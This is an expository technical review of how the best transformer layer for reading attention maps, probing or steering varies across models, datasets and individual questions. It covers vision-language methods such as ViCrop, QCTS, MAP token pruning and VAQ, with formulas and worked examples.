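# Layer selection in transformers: how the most question-responsive layer varies between inputs, and what follows for fixed-layer probes

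## Background: layers, attention over an image, and reading a model at one layer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It passes its input through a stack of similar processing blocks called layers, usually a few dozen of them. Many methods for inspecting or changing a transformer work at just one layer, which researchers choose once, using test data, and then use for every input. This choice is called layer selection. It matters because layers differ a lot in the information they hold, and because the best layer may change from one input to the next. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which take an image together with text, in *Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning*. They found that the layer whose attention over the image responds most to the question changes substantially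 between questions. Nearly all the direct evidence on this comes from small open models, many with around 7 billion parameters, so we can only guess how far it applies to the strongest commercial systems.

### Layers, heads and hidden states

Before the first layer, a language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Every layer then updates all of these vectors. The vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state at that layer. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, write the update for token *i* at layer ℓ in two steps:

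$$\hat{x}_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{MHA}^{\ell,h}(x_i^{\ell-1}), \qquad x_i^{\ell} = \hat{x}_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}(\hat{x}_i^{\ell})$$

The MHA terms come from the layer's *H* attention heads, and FFN is a small network that processes each token separately. Both steps add to the old vector instead of replacing it, and the vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer. A tool built for layer 10 therefore has the right input shape for layer 20, and nothing in the architecture determines which layer to use.

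Attention heads are the only parts of a layer where tokens exchange information. A head computes a query vector *q* for the token it is updating and a key vector *k* for every token up to that point in the sequence, and compares them:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad j \le i$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the comparisons into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The head then applies a learned projection to each token's vector and uses these weights to add up the results. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open vision-language model used in much of this research, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 1,024 separate sets of attention weights for each input.

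### From image patches to a heat map

A typical vision-language model connects an image encoder to a language model. LLaVA-1.5 cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches. The encoder and a small connecting network turn each patch into a vector of the same size as a text token's. These 576 vectors, called visual tokens, go before the question in the same sequence and make up most of it. In the counting questions that Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave to their models in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, sequences averaged about 650 tokens.

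Tokens attend only to what comes before them, so a visual token's hidden state cannot depend on a question that follows it. The question can only affect the positions after the image and the weights those positions place on the visual tokens, which are called text-to-vision attention.

To draw a heat map, one takes the 576 weights from some layer and head, folds them back into the 24 × 24 grid and lays the grid over the picture. Researchers differ on which text position the weights should come from. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, use the last token of the text, since it can draw on the whole sentence. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, use the token that opens the answer. Sun and colleagues average over all *H* heads and all *M* question tokens, so that visual token *n* gets the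 score

$$a_n^{\ell} = \frac{1}{HM}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{m=1}^{M} A_{h,m,n}^{\ell}$$

where *A* is the weight that question token *m* places on it in head *h*. They then rescale the scores to add up to 1 over the image. Two papers that both report on "the attention of layer 14" may therefore mean rather different maps.

Averaging can also hide useful attention patterns. Kang and colleagues found that the attention map averaged over layers and heads was sparse and noisy, while a few individual heads, such as heads 24 and 13 of layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, consistently attended to the described object across samples. They selected three heads once per model, using 1,000 image-text pairs, and got results competitive with models fine-tuned to locate objects. This suggests that a fixed choice can work well if it is made at the level of individual heads.

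Another defect of heat maps is that some patches are bright whatever the text is. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang and colleagues show that the same irrelevant patches light up in LLaVA-1.5-7B for the word "knife" and for the word "cup". Tokens that draw heavy attention regardless of the prompt are called attention sinks. Visual sinks lie mostly in the background, and their hidden states have extreme values in the same few fixed dimensions as the start-of-sequence token, a well-known sink in text-only models. The model's performance barely changed when the researchers stopped text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, but it dropped significantly when they did the same with an equal number of random visual tokens.

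A sink can have a high attention weight and little influence, because the text token receives the weight multiplied by the projected vector, and for sinks that product is small. A heat map shows only the weight, so its brightest spot may be an empty bit of wall. Because the weights sum to 1, a strong sink also leaves less for everything else. Sinks stay in place when the question changes, so comparing the maps for two prompts on the same image should cancel much of their effect.

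### Three uses of a single layer

The vision-language findings bear most directly on the practice of reading an attention map at one layer. Zhang and colleagues use the map to find the region that a question is about, crop it, and feed the enlarged crop to the model alongside the original image. Cropping with the layer 14 map raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images, from 47.8% to 55.2%. Sun and colleagues use attention maps to choose which visual tokens to prune, or discard, to save computation.

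A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict some property, such as whether the model is being deceptive. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe computes a score *w · x + b* from the hidden state *x* at its layer, and training fits *w* and *b*. The probe does not directly use the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

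Steering changes the model's computation by adding a steering vector *v* to the hidden state *x* at a chosen layer, giving *x + αv*, where *α* sets the strength. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) build *v* from pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question but end in opposite answer letters. They subtract one prompt's hidden state at the answer letter from the other's, then average the differences over all the pairs. This is intended to remove what the two prompts share and leave the direction of the behaviour.

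The best layer for reading attention maps need not be the best layer for probing or steering. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) derived probes and steering vectors from the same data on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found that the layer that steers a behaviour best can come well before the layer that detects it best. A result about attention maps may therefore not hold for probes or steering, so each needs its own evidence.

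### Sweeps, and why the middle layers became the usual choice

In all three practices the layer usually comes from a sweep. One tries every layer on *n* test inputs, gives layer ℓ a score *s* on each input, and keeps the layer with the best average:

$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(\ell)$$

Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer on 50 held-out questions per behaviour and chose layer 13 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Zhang and colleagues used a small held-out sample from TextVQA. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) scores layers by steerability, meaning how steeply the model's preference for the desired answer rises as *α* grows. People who build probes often use AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC is a property of the whole test set, not an average over inputs, but the procedure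 is the same in that each layer gets one score and the layer with the highest score is chosen.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, list several shortcuts for choosing a layer, including simply intervening in the middle third of the network. A careless choice can do harm. When they steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards conscientiousness, intervening at layer 15 helped, early layers had almost no effect, and some other layers gave worse results than no steering at all.

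Before middle layers became the default, Alain and Bengio found that in image classifiers the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth, which favors using the last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) is the standard reference for favoring intermediate layers in language models. Skean and colleagues used the hidden states of every layer as text embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole text) and scored them on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain was 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often around mid-depth. This held for the transformers Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, and also for Mamba, which is not a transformer.

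Skean and colleagues' explanation is that the last layer becomes too specialised in the training task, while the middle layers have discarded noise and kept most of what is useful. To measure this compression, they stack the hidden states as rows of a matrix *Z*, take the eigenvalues of *ZZ*ᵀ, divide them by their sum to get shares *pᵢ*, and compute the entropy −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. The entropy is low when a few directions carry most of the variation, and in Pythia it drops sharply in the middle of the network.

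In most of the image models Skean and colleagues tested (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), accuracy instead keeps rising to the last layer. The exception is AIM, whose accuracy peaks in the middle layers. AIM learns by predicting the patches of an image in order, much as a language model predicts words, and Skean and colleagues conclude that this style of training causes the middle-layer peak. The language half of a vision-language model learns the same way, so a similar peak is plausible there, although their experiments concern embeddings, not attention maps.

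Later work partly supports this. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that intermediate layers beat the final one in all nine of the newer models it covers, which have 1 to 12 billion parameters. However, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that quality on classification, retrieval and similarity tasks rose, fell in the middle layers and then recovered, typically peaking in the last few layers, though not consistently the very last. Avoiding the final layer therefore seems well supported, but choosing the middle one is more of a rule of thumb. All these results are averages over whole datasets, which could look the same whether or not the best layer varies between individual inputs.

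### Models, datasets and single inputs

"The best layer varies" can mean three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The best layer can differ between models. Panickssery and colleagues found layer 13 best in the smaller Llama 2 model and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. The differences can be much larger between model families. Bi and colleagues found that the locations of image-attending heads had correlations above 0.8 within a family and below 0.1 across families. For probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in an agent's inputs, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) puts the peak at a very early layer in Qwen3.5-9B and an early-to-middle layer in Qwen3.5-27B. An effective remedy is to repeat the layer sweep for each model, as *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing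 Reasoning Failures* (2026) does at each model size.

It can also mean that the best layer differs between datasets or tasks. Sun and colleagues pruned the visual tokens of LLaVA-NeXT-7B to 11.1%, using the attention of each layer in turn, and the best layer was not the same on all five benchmarks. In text models, shallow layers handle simpler tasks and more abstract tasks need deeper layers, according to work reviewed in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026). A sweep helps here too, provided the test data resemble the data of the intended use. The prompt-injection study recommends choosing the layer on a small labelled calibration set and then fixing it.

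The best layer may also differ between individual inputs, within one model and one dataset. Sun and colleagues report this for questions about images, and Gadgil and colleagues report it for steering prompts. A sweep can't fix this, because it returns one layer for all inputs. Only this third kind of variation is an argument against a fixed layer already tuned carefully for the model and data.

In an invented example, each layer gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well its attention map picks out the object in the question.

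| | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | **0.9** | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Question B | 0.4 | **0.8** | 0.6 |
| Question C | 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.9** |
| Average | 0.50 | **0.70** | 0.57 |

A sweep correctly picks layer 14, which does best on average, although it is the best layer only for question B. Using the best layer for each question, called the oracle layer, would average 0.87. That is 0.17 above layer 14 and is the most that choosing a layer per question could gain here. Achieving any of that gain requires a rule that finds the layer without knowing the answer, and a poor rule can do worse than layer 14. Choosing at random among the three layers would average only 0.59, because layers 10 and 18 fail badly on the questions that don't suit them, while layer 14 is decent on all three. A fixed layer can therefore work better than choosing a layer per question, even when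 the best layer changes with every question.

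## Measurements against labelled objects: how far the best layer moves

To measure how much the best layer moves, researchers need images in which someone has marked the right region for each question. Sun and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions from GQA, a public collection of questions about photographs that comes with boxes drawn around the objects. The two questions in a pair are about the same image but refer to different objects, such as a boat and the grass. For each of the 1,000 questions, the object it refers to is the target, and the object from the other question is the distractor.

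Some objects, perhaps large or central ones, draw attention whatever the question is, so a map could score well on them even if the question had no effect on it. The pairs control for this by using every object once as a target and once as a distractor. If the question has no effect on a layer's map, the map's average scores on targets and distractors are equal, so any gap between them comes from the question.

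### From the first layer to the last

At each layer, Sun and colleagues took the set *T* of the 128 visual tokens with the highest attention and checked how much of each object's box *B* those tokens cover:

$$\mathrm{coverage}^{\ell}(B) = \frac{|T^{\ell} \cap B|}{|B|}$$

In the example image, one question is about the boat and the other is about the grass. At layer 0, the top tokens mostly come from the end of the visual sequence, so they reflect position more than content. At layer 7, the top tokens are still much the same for both questions. At layer 14, they differ, and each question's top tokens are concentrated on the object it is about. In later layers, the difference shrinks again.

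The averages over all 1,000 questions show the same pattern. Targets and distractors have similar coverage in the early layers. Towards the middle, target coverage rises while distractor coverage falls. Both decline in the late layers, so the top tokens there increasingly lie outside both objects.

This agrees with the usual preference for middle layers, but an average can't show whether the individual questions all peak at the same layer.

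### The best layer for each question

To find out, Sun and colleagues scored every layer on every question with a measure they call ROI-NSS. They normalise the attention scores over all visual tokens and average the normalised scores inside the target's box. They don't spell out the normalisation, but the name points to normalised scanpath saliency, a standard way of comparing heat maps with human eye movements. That measure uses z-scores, which would give

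$$\text{ROI-NSS}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{n \in B}\frac{a_n^{\ell} - \mu^{\ell}}{\sigma^{\ell}}$$

where *a* is the attention on visual token *n*, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation over the whole image. A score of 0 means that the target gets no more attention than an average patch. A score of 2 means that its patches lie two standard deviations above average.

If these are z-scores, the highest possible score for a box that fills a fraction *f* of the image is √((1 − *f*)/*f*), which is 3 for an object filling a tenth of the image and about 1.5 for one filling three tenths. Scores are therefore hard to compare between objects, but they can be compared between layers on the same question, which is the comparison the study needs. An attention sink outside the box also lowers the score of an otherwise good map, because its very bright patch raises *σ*.

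On this measure, a question's oracle layer is the one with the highest ROI-NSS. High scores were concentrated in the middle layers, but the peak varied substantially from question to question. Sun and colleagues compared the oracle with layer 14, the best fixed choice, and with a layer drawn at random from 8 to 24 for each question:

| Choice of layer | Target coverage | ROI-NSS | Average distance from oracle layer | Is the best layer | Is in the best three | Is in the best five |
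|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle layer | 66.2% | 2.728 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 14 | 61.3% | 2.056 | 4.6 | 22.8% | 42.5% | 52.7% |
| Random, 8 to 24 | 56.5% | 1.210 | 6.5 | 5.8% | 16.0% | 26.3% |

Layer 14, the best fixed layer, is the oracle layer for fewer than a quarter of the questions. For almost half of the questions, at least five other layers do better. The average distance between layer 14 and the oracle layer is 4.6 layers, or about six if we exclude the questions where they are the same.

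In the random row, a layer drawn from the 17 between 8 and 24 would match the oracle layer 5.9% of the time if the oracle layer always fell in that range, and 3.1% of the time if oracle layers were spread evenly over a 32-layer model. The observed 5.8% suggests that most oracle layers lie between 8 and 24, although with 1,000 questions the sampling error leaves room for a fair number of exceptions. The best layer seems to stay in this broad middle band and to move a good deal within it.

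The loss from using layer 14 for every input depends on the measure. Layer 14 reaches 93% of the oracle's coverage but only 75% of its ROI-NSS. Coverage allows 128 tokens, enough for even a blurred map to include most of the object, whereas ROI-NSS is higher when the map concentrates on the object. Someone who keeps a hundred or more tokens after pruning may therefore lose little by using layer 14 throughout, while someone who wants a sharp map for a particular question could lose more.

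The oracle uses the label to pick the highest of many scores, so part of both gaps may be due to chance. But it maximises ROI-NSS, not coverage, so a layer chosen for coverage could score above 66.2%. A selector that uses no labels also beat layer 14 on these questions, so at least part of the gap can be closed without them.

Sun and colleagues don't name the model behind these measurements. They ran their other experiments on three open models with about 7 billion parameters, and the most likely of these is LLaVA-1.5-7B. It represents an image with 576 visual tokens, so 128 tokens are 22% of the image. LLaVA-NeXT-7B uses up to 2,880, so 128 could be as little as 4%, which would make even the random layers' 56.5% coverage hard to explain. Layer 14 is also the layer other researchers have found best for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Whichever model it was, the 22.8% describes one small model on one dataset.

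The study's abstract refers to the layer "most responsive to the question", but ROI-NSS finds the layer whose attention falls most heavily on the right object. These may often be the same layer, though attention can also shift a lot when the question changes and still land in the wrong place. The GQA figures therefore show only that the best *localising* layer varies between inputs.

### Different datasets, same model

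Because localisation is a means to an end, Sun and colleagues also ran their pruning test on LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They first recorded every layer's attention on the full image. They then ran the model again once per layer, each time removing the tokens with low attention at that layer before the language model's first layer. This procedure would save no computation in practice, because it requires a full run first, but it compares the layers fairly because the tokens are always removed at the same point.

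On the five benchmarks, accuracy generally rose with the depth of the layer that supplied the attention, up to the middle of the network, and then fell. With each benchmark's best layer, the pruned model's accuracy stayed close to that of the unpruned model.

Another of their experiments suggests that the differences between good layers can be small. They trained a small predictor to imitate the attention of one fixed layer and used its predictions to prune LLaVA-1.5-7B to 64 visual tokens. The three best layers to imitate were 11, 14 and 24, and the pruned models kept 96.6%, 96.4% and 96.5% of the original performance respectively. The best of the three varied with the benchmark. Layer 14 led on GQA and TextVQA, layer 11 on MME (a broad test of perception and reasoning) and on a test for imagined objects, and layer 24 on the English version of MMBench, a general benchmark. Many of these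 leads are under one point, and the choice among the three hardly affected average performance, even though layers 11 and 24 are 13 layers apart.

*Bits, Not Boxes* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison across more models. It measures pointing accuracy, the share of questions for which the highest point of a map falls on the object asked about. To limit the effect of sinks, the maps compare attention under the question with attention under a generic prompt. The questions came from three sources: COCO photographs, with questions about whether an object is present or what colour it is; RefCOCO, with questions about where a described object is; and V* Bench, with 191 questions about very small objects in detailed images. The table gives the best single layer for each model and dataset, with its pointing accuracy in brackets.

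| Model | Number of layers | COCO | RefCOCO | V* Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 30 | 17 (0.54) | 21 (0.48) | not tested |
| SmolVLM-500M | 32 | 20 (0.71) | 20 (0.51) | 29 (0.11) |
| InternVL3-1B | 24 | 14 (0.58) | 22 (0.72) | 15 (0.08) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 16 (0.80) | 17 (0.80) | 17 (0.38) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 23 (0.92) | 23 (0.90) | 24 (0.46) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 14 (0.89) | 14 (0.67) | 14 (0.23) |

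For the three larger models, the best layer moves by at most one layer between datasets. Within a dataset, the choice depends little on which images are used. Fu and colleagues selected a layer on one half of the COCO images, and for all six models it was also the best layer on the other half. On RefCOCO, the best layer was the same on both halves for five models and differed by one layer for InternVL3-1B.

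They made a similar check with the maps that Zhang and colleagues use for cropping, which also compare two prompts. The layer chosen on COCO was also the best on V* Bench for Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B (in a tie with its neighbour) and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The best layer moved from 20 to 28 for SmolVLM-500M and from 14 to 15 for InternVL3-1B. These two exceptions are weak evidence, because neither model can really find the small objects in V* Bench. With Fu and colleagues' own maps, even the best layer of SmolVLM-500M was right on only about 21 of the 191 questions, and that of InternVL3-1B on about 16, so a few lucky hits could decide which layer scores best.

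The shift between COCO and RefCOCO in InternVL3-1B is much better supported. This model locates objects in two separate ranges, layers 13 to 15 and layers 20 to 23. On RefCOCO, layers 20 to 22 point correctly for 71 to 72% of the questions. On COCO, the later range is right for only 45 to 49%, while layer 14 reaches 58%. Tuning the layer on RefCOCO and using it on COCO would therefore lose about ten points. Two models from another family, Janus-Pro, also show large shifts. With Zhang and colleagues' maps, the tuned layer was 17 on COCO and 13 on RefCOCO for the 1-billion-parameter version, and 16 and 23 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The datasets differ in both question wording and objects, so we can't tell from these results which of the two is responsible.

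Even a small error in depth can sometimes greatly reduce accuracy. When Fu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-2B larger images, 896 pixels on a side, tuning on COCO selected layer 18, which pointed correctly for 76% of the COCO questions but only 22.5% of those in V* Bench. Averaging the maps of all layers, which requires no choice of layer, gave 36% on V* Bench.

Layer 14 is the best layer for LLaVA-1.5-7B on all three datasets here. It is also the best fixed choice in the GQA study, which may have used the same model, but it is the best layer for only 22.8% of individual questions there. The best layer on average can be very stable across datasets even when the best layer for single questions varies.

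The table also suggests that this movement could matter more on V* Bench than on COCO. On COCO, layer 14 already points to the right object for 89% of the questions, so choosing another layer could help with at most 11% of them. On V* Bench, layer 14 misses the right object 77% of the time, though other layers may miss the same objects.

### Studies that choose the layer once

Other researchers use labelled boxes to choose one layer and then keep it for every input. In *ChronoVision*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a 9-billion-parameter model to put shuffled video frames in the right order. Part of the training pushes the model's attention at one layer towards the region where something changes. Before this training, they ran the model on a separate set of labelled images and chose the layer with the highest average concentration of attention inside the boxes.

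Shen and colleagues give several reasons. Choosing the layer before training, on separate data, avoids fitting it to the tasks they later test the model on. The best layer was consistently an intermediate one across the models they examined. In preliminary experiments, combining several layers diluted the signal and added noise from neighbouring layers.

The finding about intermediate layers is again an average over a dataset, and it is compatible with the GQA study, where most peaks also fall in a middle band. The point about dilution has some support for plain averages. For Zhang and colleagues' maps, Fu and colleagues found a pointing accuracy of 0.664 on COCO when they averaged all layers equally and 0.731 when they used one tuned layer per model. A weighted average that gives poor layers little influence might still avoid dilution.

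Shen and colleagues also have a reason for using a fixed layer that they don't list. They change the model so that attention at the chosen layer falls on the right region, so the layer only has to be a good starting point, and it matters less whether it was already the best one for every image. This reason doesn't apply to someone who reads attention maps from a finished model.

Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, use a fixed block of six layers instead of one. They study models that write out long chains of reasoning, and found that attention to the relevant part of the image declined as the text grew in all nine combinations of model and dataset, typically by more than half. They chose the layers separately for each model, using 100 images with labelled boxes that they did not use in the main study. They computed an AUROC for each layer's attention, with the visual tokens inside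 the box as the positive examples, then averaged it over the images and kept the six layers around the peak.

They select layers because an average over the whole network would mix layers that locate the evidence with layers that don't. A fixed block also suits their measurement, since if the layers changed during the reasoning, a fall in attention could reflect that change. They compare groups of several hundred answers, so a layer that is imperfect for some questions does less harm than it would in a map of a single image.

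For GLM-4.6V-Flash, which has 40 layers, the block is layers 15 to 20, close to the middle. For the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B, it is layers 0 to 5, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.77. This is surprising because Fu and colleagues found the best layers of Qwen3-VL far deeper, at 16 or 17 in the smaller model and 23 or 24 in the larger.

Raghu and Pandev consider the early peak consistent with the design of Qwen3-VL, which feeds image features into several layers of the language model. But the two studies also differ in the model versions, the images, the score and, perhaps most importantly, the map. Raghu and Pandev use plain attention, while Fu and colleagues compare two prompts. Plain attention in an early layer might favour prominent objects whatever the question. Since people tend to ask about prominent objects, such a layer could reach an AUROC well above 0.5 without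 responding to the question. In the GQA study, early layers covered targets and distractors about equally, which would not be detectable with a calibration set that labels only one object per image. Adding a second labelled object and a second question for each image would show whether the early layers of Qwen3-VL respond to the question or only to the image.

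## Choosing a layer for each question by comparing two prompts

Another way to check whether a layer responds to the question is to run the model twice on the same image, once with the question and once with a generic or empty reference prompt. A layer that responds only to the image will produce nearly the same attention map both times. The second run takes extra time, but the method needs no labelled objects, so it works for any new question and image.

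### ViCrop: two prompts, one layer

Zhang and colleagues use such a comparison in their cropping method, which they call ViCrop. Their reference prompt is "Write a general description of the image." At the token that opens the answer, they average the attention over all heads, which gives every image patch *n* a score *ā* at each layer ℓ. They then divide the score under the question by the score under the reference prompt:

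$$r_n^{\ell} = \frac{\bar{a}_n^{\ell}(\text{question})}{\bar{a}_n^{\ell}(\text{reference})}$$

A ratio of 3 means the patch gets three times as much attention under the question as under the generic instruction. For attention sinks, the ratio tends to stay near 1.

A ratio does not measure how much attention a patch gained. If attention to one patch rises from 0.001 to 0.004 and to another from 0.1 to 0.3, the first has the higher ratio, although the second gained far more. CARVE, a later cropping method that Fu and colleagues tested, adds a small constant to the denominator, which weakens this effect.

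ViCrop uses the ratio from one layer per model, layer 14 for LLaVA-1.5. InstructBLIP, another small open model, has a network between the image encoder and the language model whose attention layers blend the patches into a fixed set of visual tokens. Zhang and colleagues trace the attention back through this network, so they have to choose a layer in it (layer 2) as well as one in the language model (layer 15).

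Fu and colleagues count the layer sweep behind these choices as tuning with labelled boxes, so each new model needs labelled data. Zhang and colleagues compared layers using boxes they had marked by hand around the answer in the image for 4,370 TextVQA questions. For each layer, they summed the ratios inside the box and divided by the average sum for boxes of the same size across the image. The result was above 1 in most layers of all four models they examined, and about as high when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly.

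When Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratio over all layers instead of using the tuned one, TextVQA accuracy rose from 55.2% to 55.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and fell from 45.4% to 44.4% for InstructBLIP. Many layers therefore contain some information about where to crop, and the exact choice of layer may matter little for this task.

To place the crop, ViCrop slides windows of several sizes over the map and, for each size, finds the position where the values inside the window have the largest sum. It then picks the size whose largest sum exceeds the sums at neighbouring positions by the most, because moving a window slightly hardly changes its sum if the window is far too large or too small. Cropping helps less with counting and with relations between objects, since one crop shows only one region.

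ViCrop uses the reference prompt only to clean up the map, and it uses the same layer for every question. But the two runs produce maps for every layer, so we can also use them to choose a layer for each question.

### Question Contrastive Teacher Selection

Sun and colleagues do this with a method they call Question Contrastive Teacher Selection (QCTS). It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the image and the question, and take each layer's map, again averaging over heads and question tokens and rescaling the result to add up to 1. Call this map *p*.
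2. Replace the question with "What is shown in this image?", leave the rest of the input unchanged, and compute the maps again. Call the result *q*.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between *p* and *q* at each layer, and choose the layer where it is largest.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two distributions differ by comparing each of them with their average *m*:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_n p_n \log_2\frac{p_n}{m_n} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_n q_n \log_2\frac{q_n}{m_n}, \qquad m_n = \frac{p_n+q_n}{2}$$

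The divergence is 0 bits when the two maps are identical and 1 bit when no token gets attention in both. Each token counts in proportion to the attention it gets, so the divergence, unlike ViCrop's ratio, barely changes when a patch's attention rises from 0.001 to 0.004.

Sun and colleagues chose a reference question that names no object, attribute, relation or region, so that it gives a general baseline for the image. The aim is to find a good middle layer, but the candidates are all the layers of the model, so the rule can select the first or last layer if attention changes most there.

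In a hypothetical example, an image has four visual tokens, and the candidate layers are B and C. Token 1 shows a prominent object that draws most attention under the reference question. Question 1 is about the object in token 2, and question 2 is about the object in token 3.

| | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|
| Attention under the reference question | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
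| Attention under question 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Divergence for question 1 | 0.10 bits | **0.20 bits** |
| Attention under question 2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Divergence for question 2 | **0.37 bits** | 0.01 bits |

For question 1 at layer B, the average of the two maps is (0.55, 0.25, 0.1, 0.1). The first sum in the formula is 0.087 bits and the second is 0.111 bits. Half of each adds up to about 0.10 bits.

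QCTS chooses layer C for question 1 and layer B for question 2. Both times, the chosen layer has a clear peak of 0.7 on the right token, while the other layer has a tie between the right token and token 1. Using one fixed layer for both questions would give a tie on one of them.

This is true only for plain attention. For question 1 at layer B, ViCrop's ratio is about 0.6 for token 1 and 4 for token 2, so it identifies the right token even at the layer QCTS does not choose. For question 2 at layer C, the ratio is 0.75 for token 1 and 1.5 for token 3, so it again identifies the right token. With ratio maps, either layer would work for both questions. Choosing the layer per question may therefore matter less when the map already comes from comparing two prompts.

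QCTS would also choose layer C for question 1 if the layer had moved its attention to token 4, the wrong object, because the divergence would still be 0.20 bits.

### A predictor that prunes before the first layer

QCTS can't save computation by itself, because the model must process every visual token through all the earlier layers before a middle layer's attention is available. Reading the attention weights also makes it hard to use fast attention code such as FlashAttention, which avoids storing them. Sun and colleagues therefore use QCTS only to prepare training targets for their pruning method, Middle-layer Attention Prediction (MAP).

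MAP uses the same kind of small predictor as their fixed-layer experiment, but its target for each training example is the plain attention *p* of the layer that QCTS chose. The vision-language model itself stays unchanged. The predictor works with what is available before the first layer, namely the vectors *v* of the visual tokens and the vectors *t* of the *M* question tokens. It passes them through two small networks, *f* with subscripts V and T, and then compares them much as an attention head would:

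$$\hat{p}_n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}_n\left(\frac{(W_Q f_T(t_m))\cdot(W_K f_V(v_n))}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

*W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub> are learned matrices, and *d* is the dimension of the vectors they produce. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ *p* log(*p*/*p̂*), which is large when the predictor gives little weight to tokens that get a lot of attention in the target.

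When a new question arrives, MAP first keeps a set of tokens with the highest predicted attention. It then adds tokens one at a time until it reaches its token budget, each time choosing the token with the highest product of predicted attention and novelty. Novelty is the length of the part of the token's vector that no combination of the vectors already kept can reproduce. This avoids filling the budget with near-identical patches.

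The novelty term helps more when fewer visual tokens are kept. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised average performance, measured relative to the unpruned model, by 0.3 points with 128 tokens and by 1.3 points with 32. Pruning saves the most time in models that use many visual tokens. LLaVA-NeXT-7B took an average of 90 milliseconds end to end with 160 of its 2,880 visual tokens, compared with 278 milliseconds with all of them.

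So the per-question choice of layer affects only MAP's training targets, which may come from layer 11 for one example and layer 18 for another. MAP never chooses a layer while it is in use.

The predictor also receives much less information than the layers it imitates. The question token vectors come directly from the model's embedding layer, so each one represents a word or word piece without its context. The predictor processes them separately, with some information about their positions, and averages the results. It would probably have difficulty distinguishing "the cup on the book" from "the book on the cup". The predictor may not reproduce the full benefit of a better target, so MAP's results are an indirect test of QCTS.

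### Visual Activation by Query

In *Beyond Static Cropping*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that simple recognition relies on middle layers, while complex questions need visual information again at deeper ones. Their method, LASER, chooses a layer for each question when the model answers it, using a score called Visual Activation by Query (VAQ).

The reference prompt for VAQ is the original prompt with only the question removed. The system instructions, the image and the words that introduce the answer all remain. Zhu and colleagues read the attention at the end of the prompt, just before the model produces its first answer token. For each head *h* at layer ℓ, they subtract the attention without the question from the attention with it, and keep only the increases:

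$$c_n^{\ell,h} = \max\left(0,\; a_n^{\ell,h}(\text{with question}) - a_n^{\ell,h}(\text{without question})\right)$$

The head's score is the length of this vector, √(Σ *c*²). At each layer, VAQ averages the scores of the *K* highest-scoring heads, then chooses the layer with the highest average. When Fu and colleagues re-implemented VAQ, they set *K* to 3 for their main comparison.

A token whose attention stays the same or falls adds nothing to the score. Because the increases are squared, concentrated increases count for more than scattered ones. A gain of 0.4 on one token gives a score of 0.4, while a gain of 0.1 on each of four tokens gives 0.2. VAQ therefore tends to give higher scores to layers where a few heads focus on a small region, which may suit questions about single objects better than questions about a whole scene.

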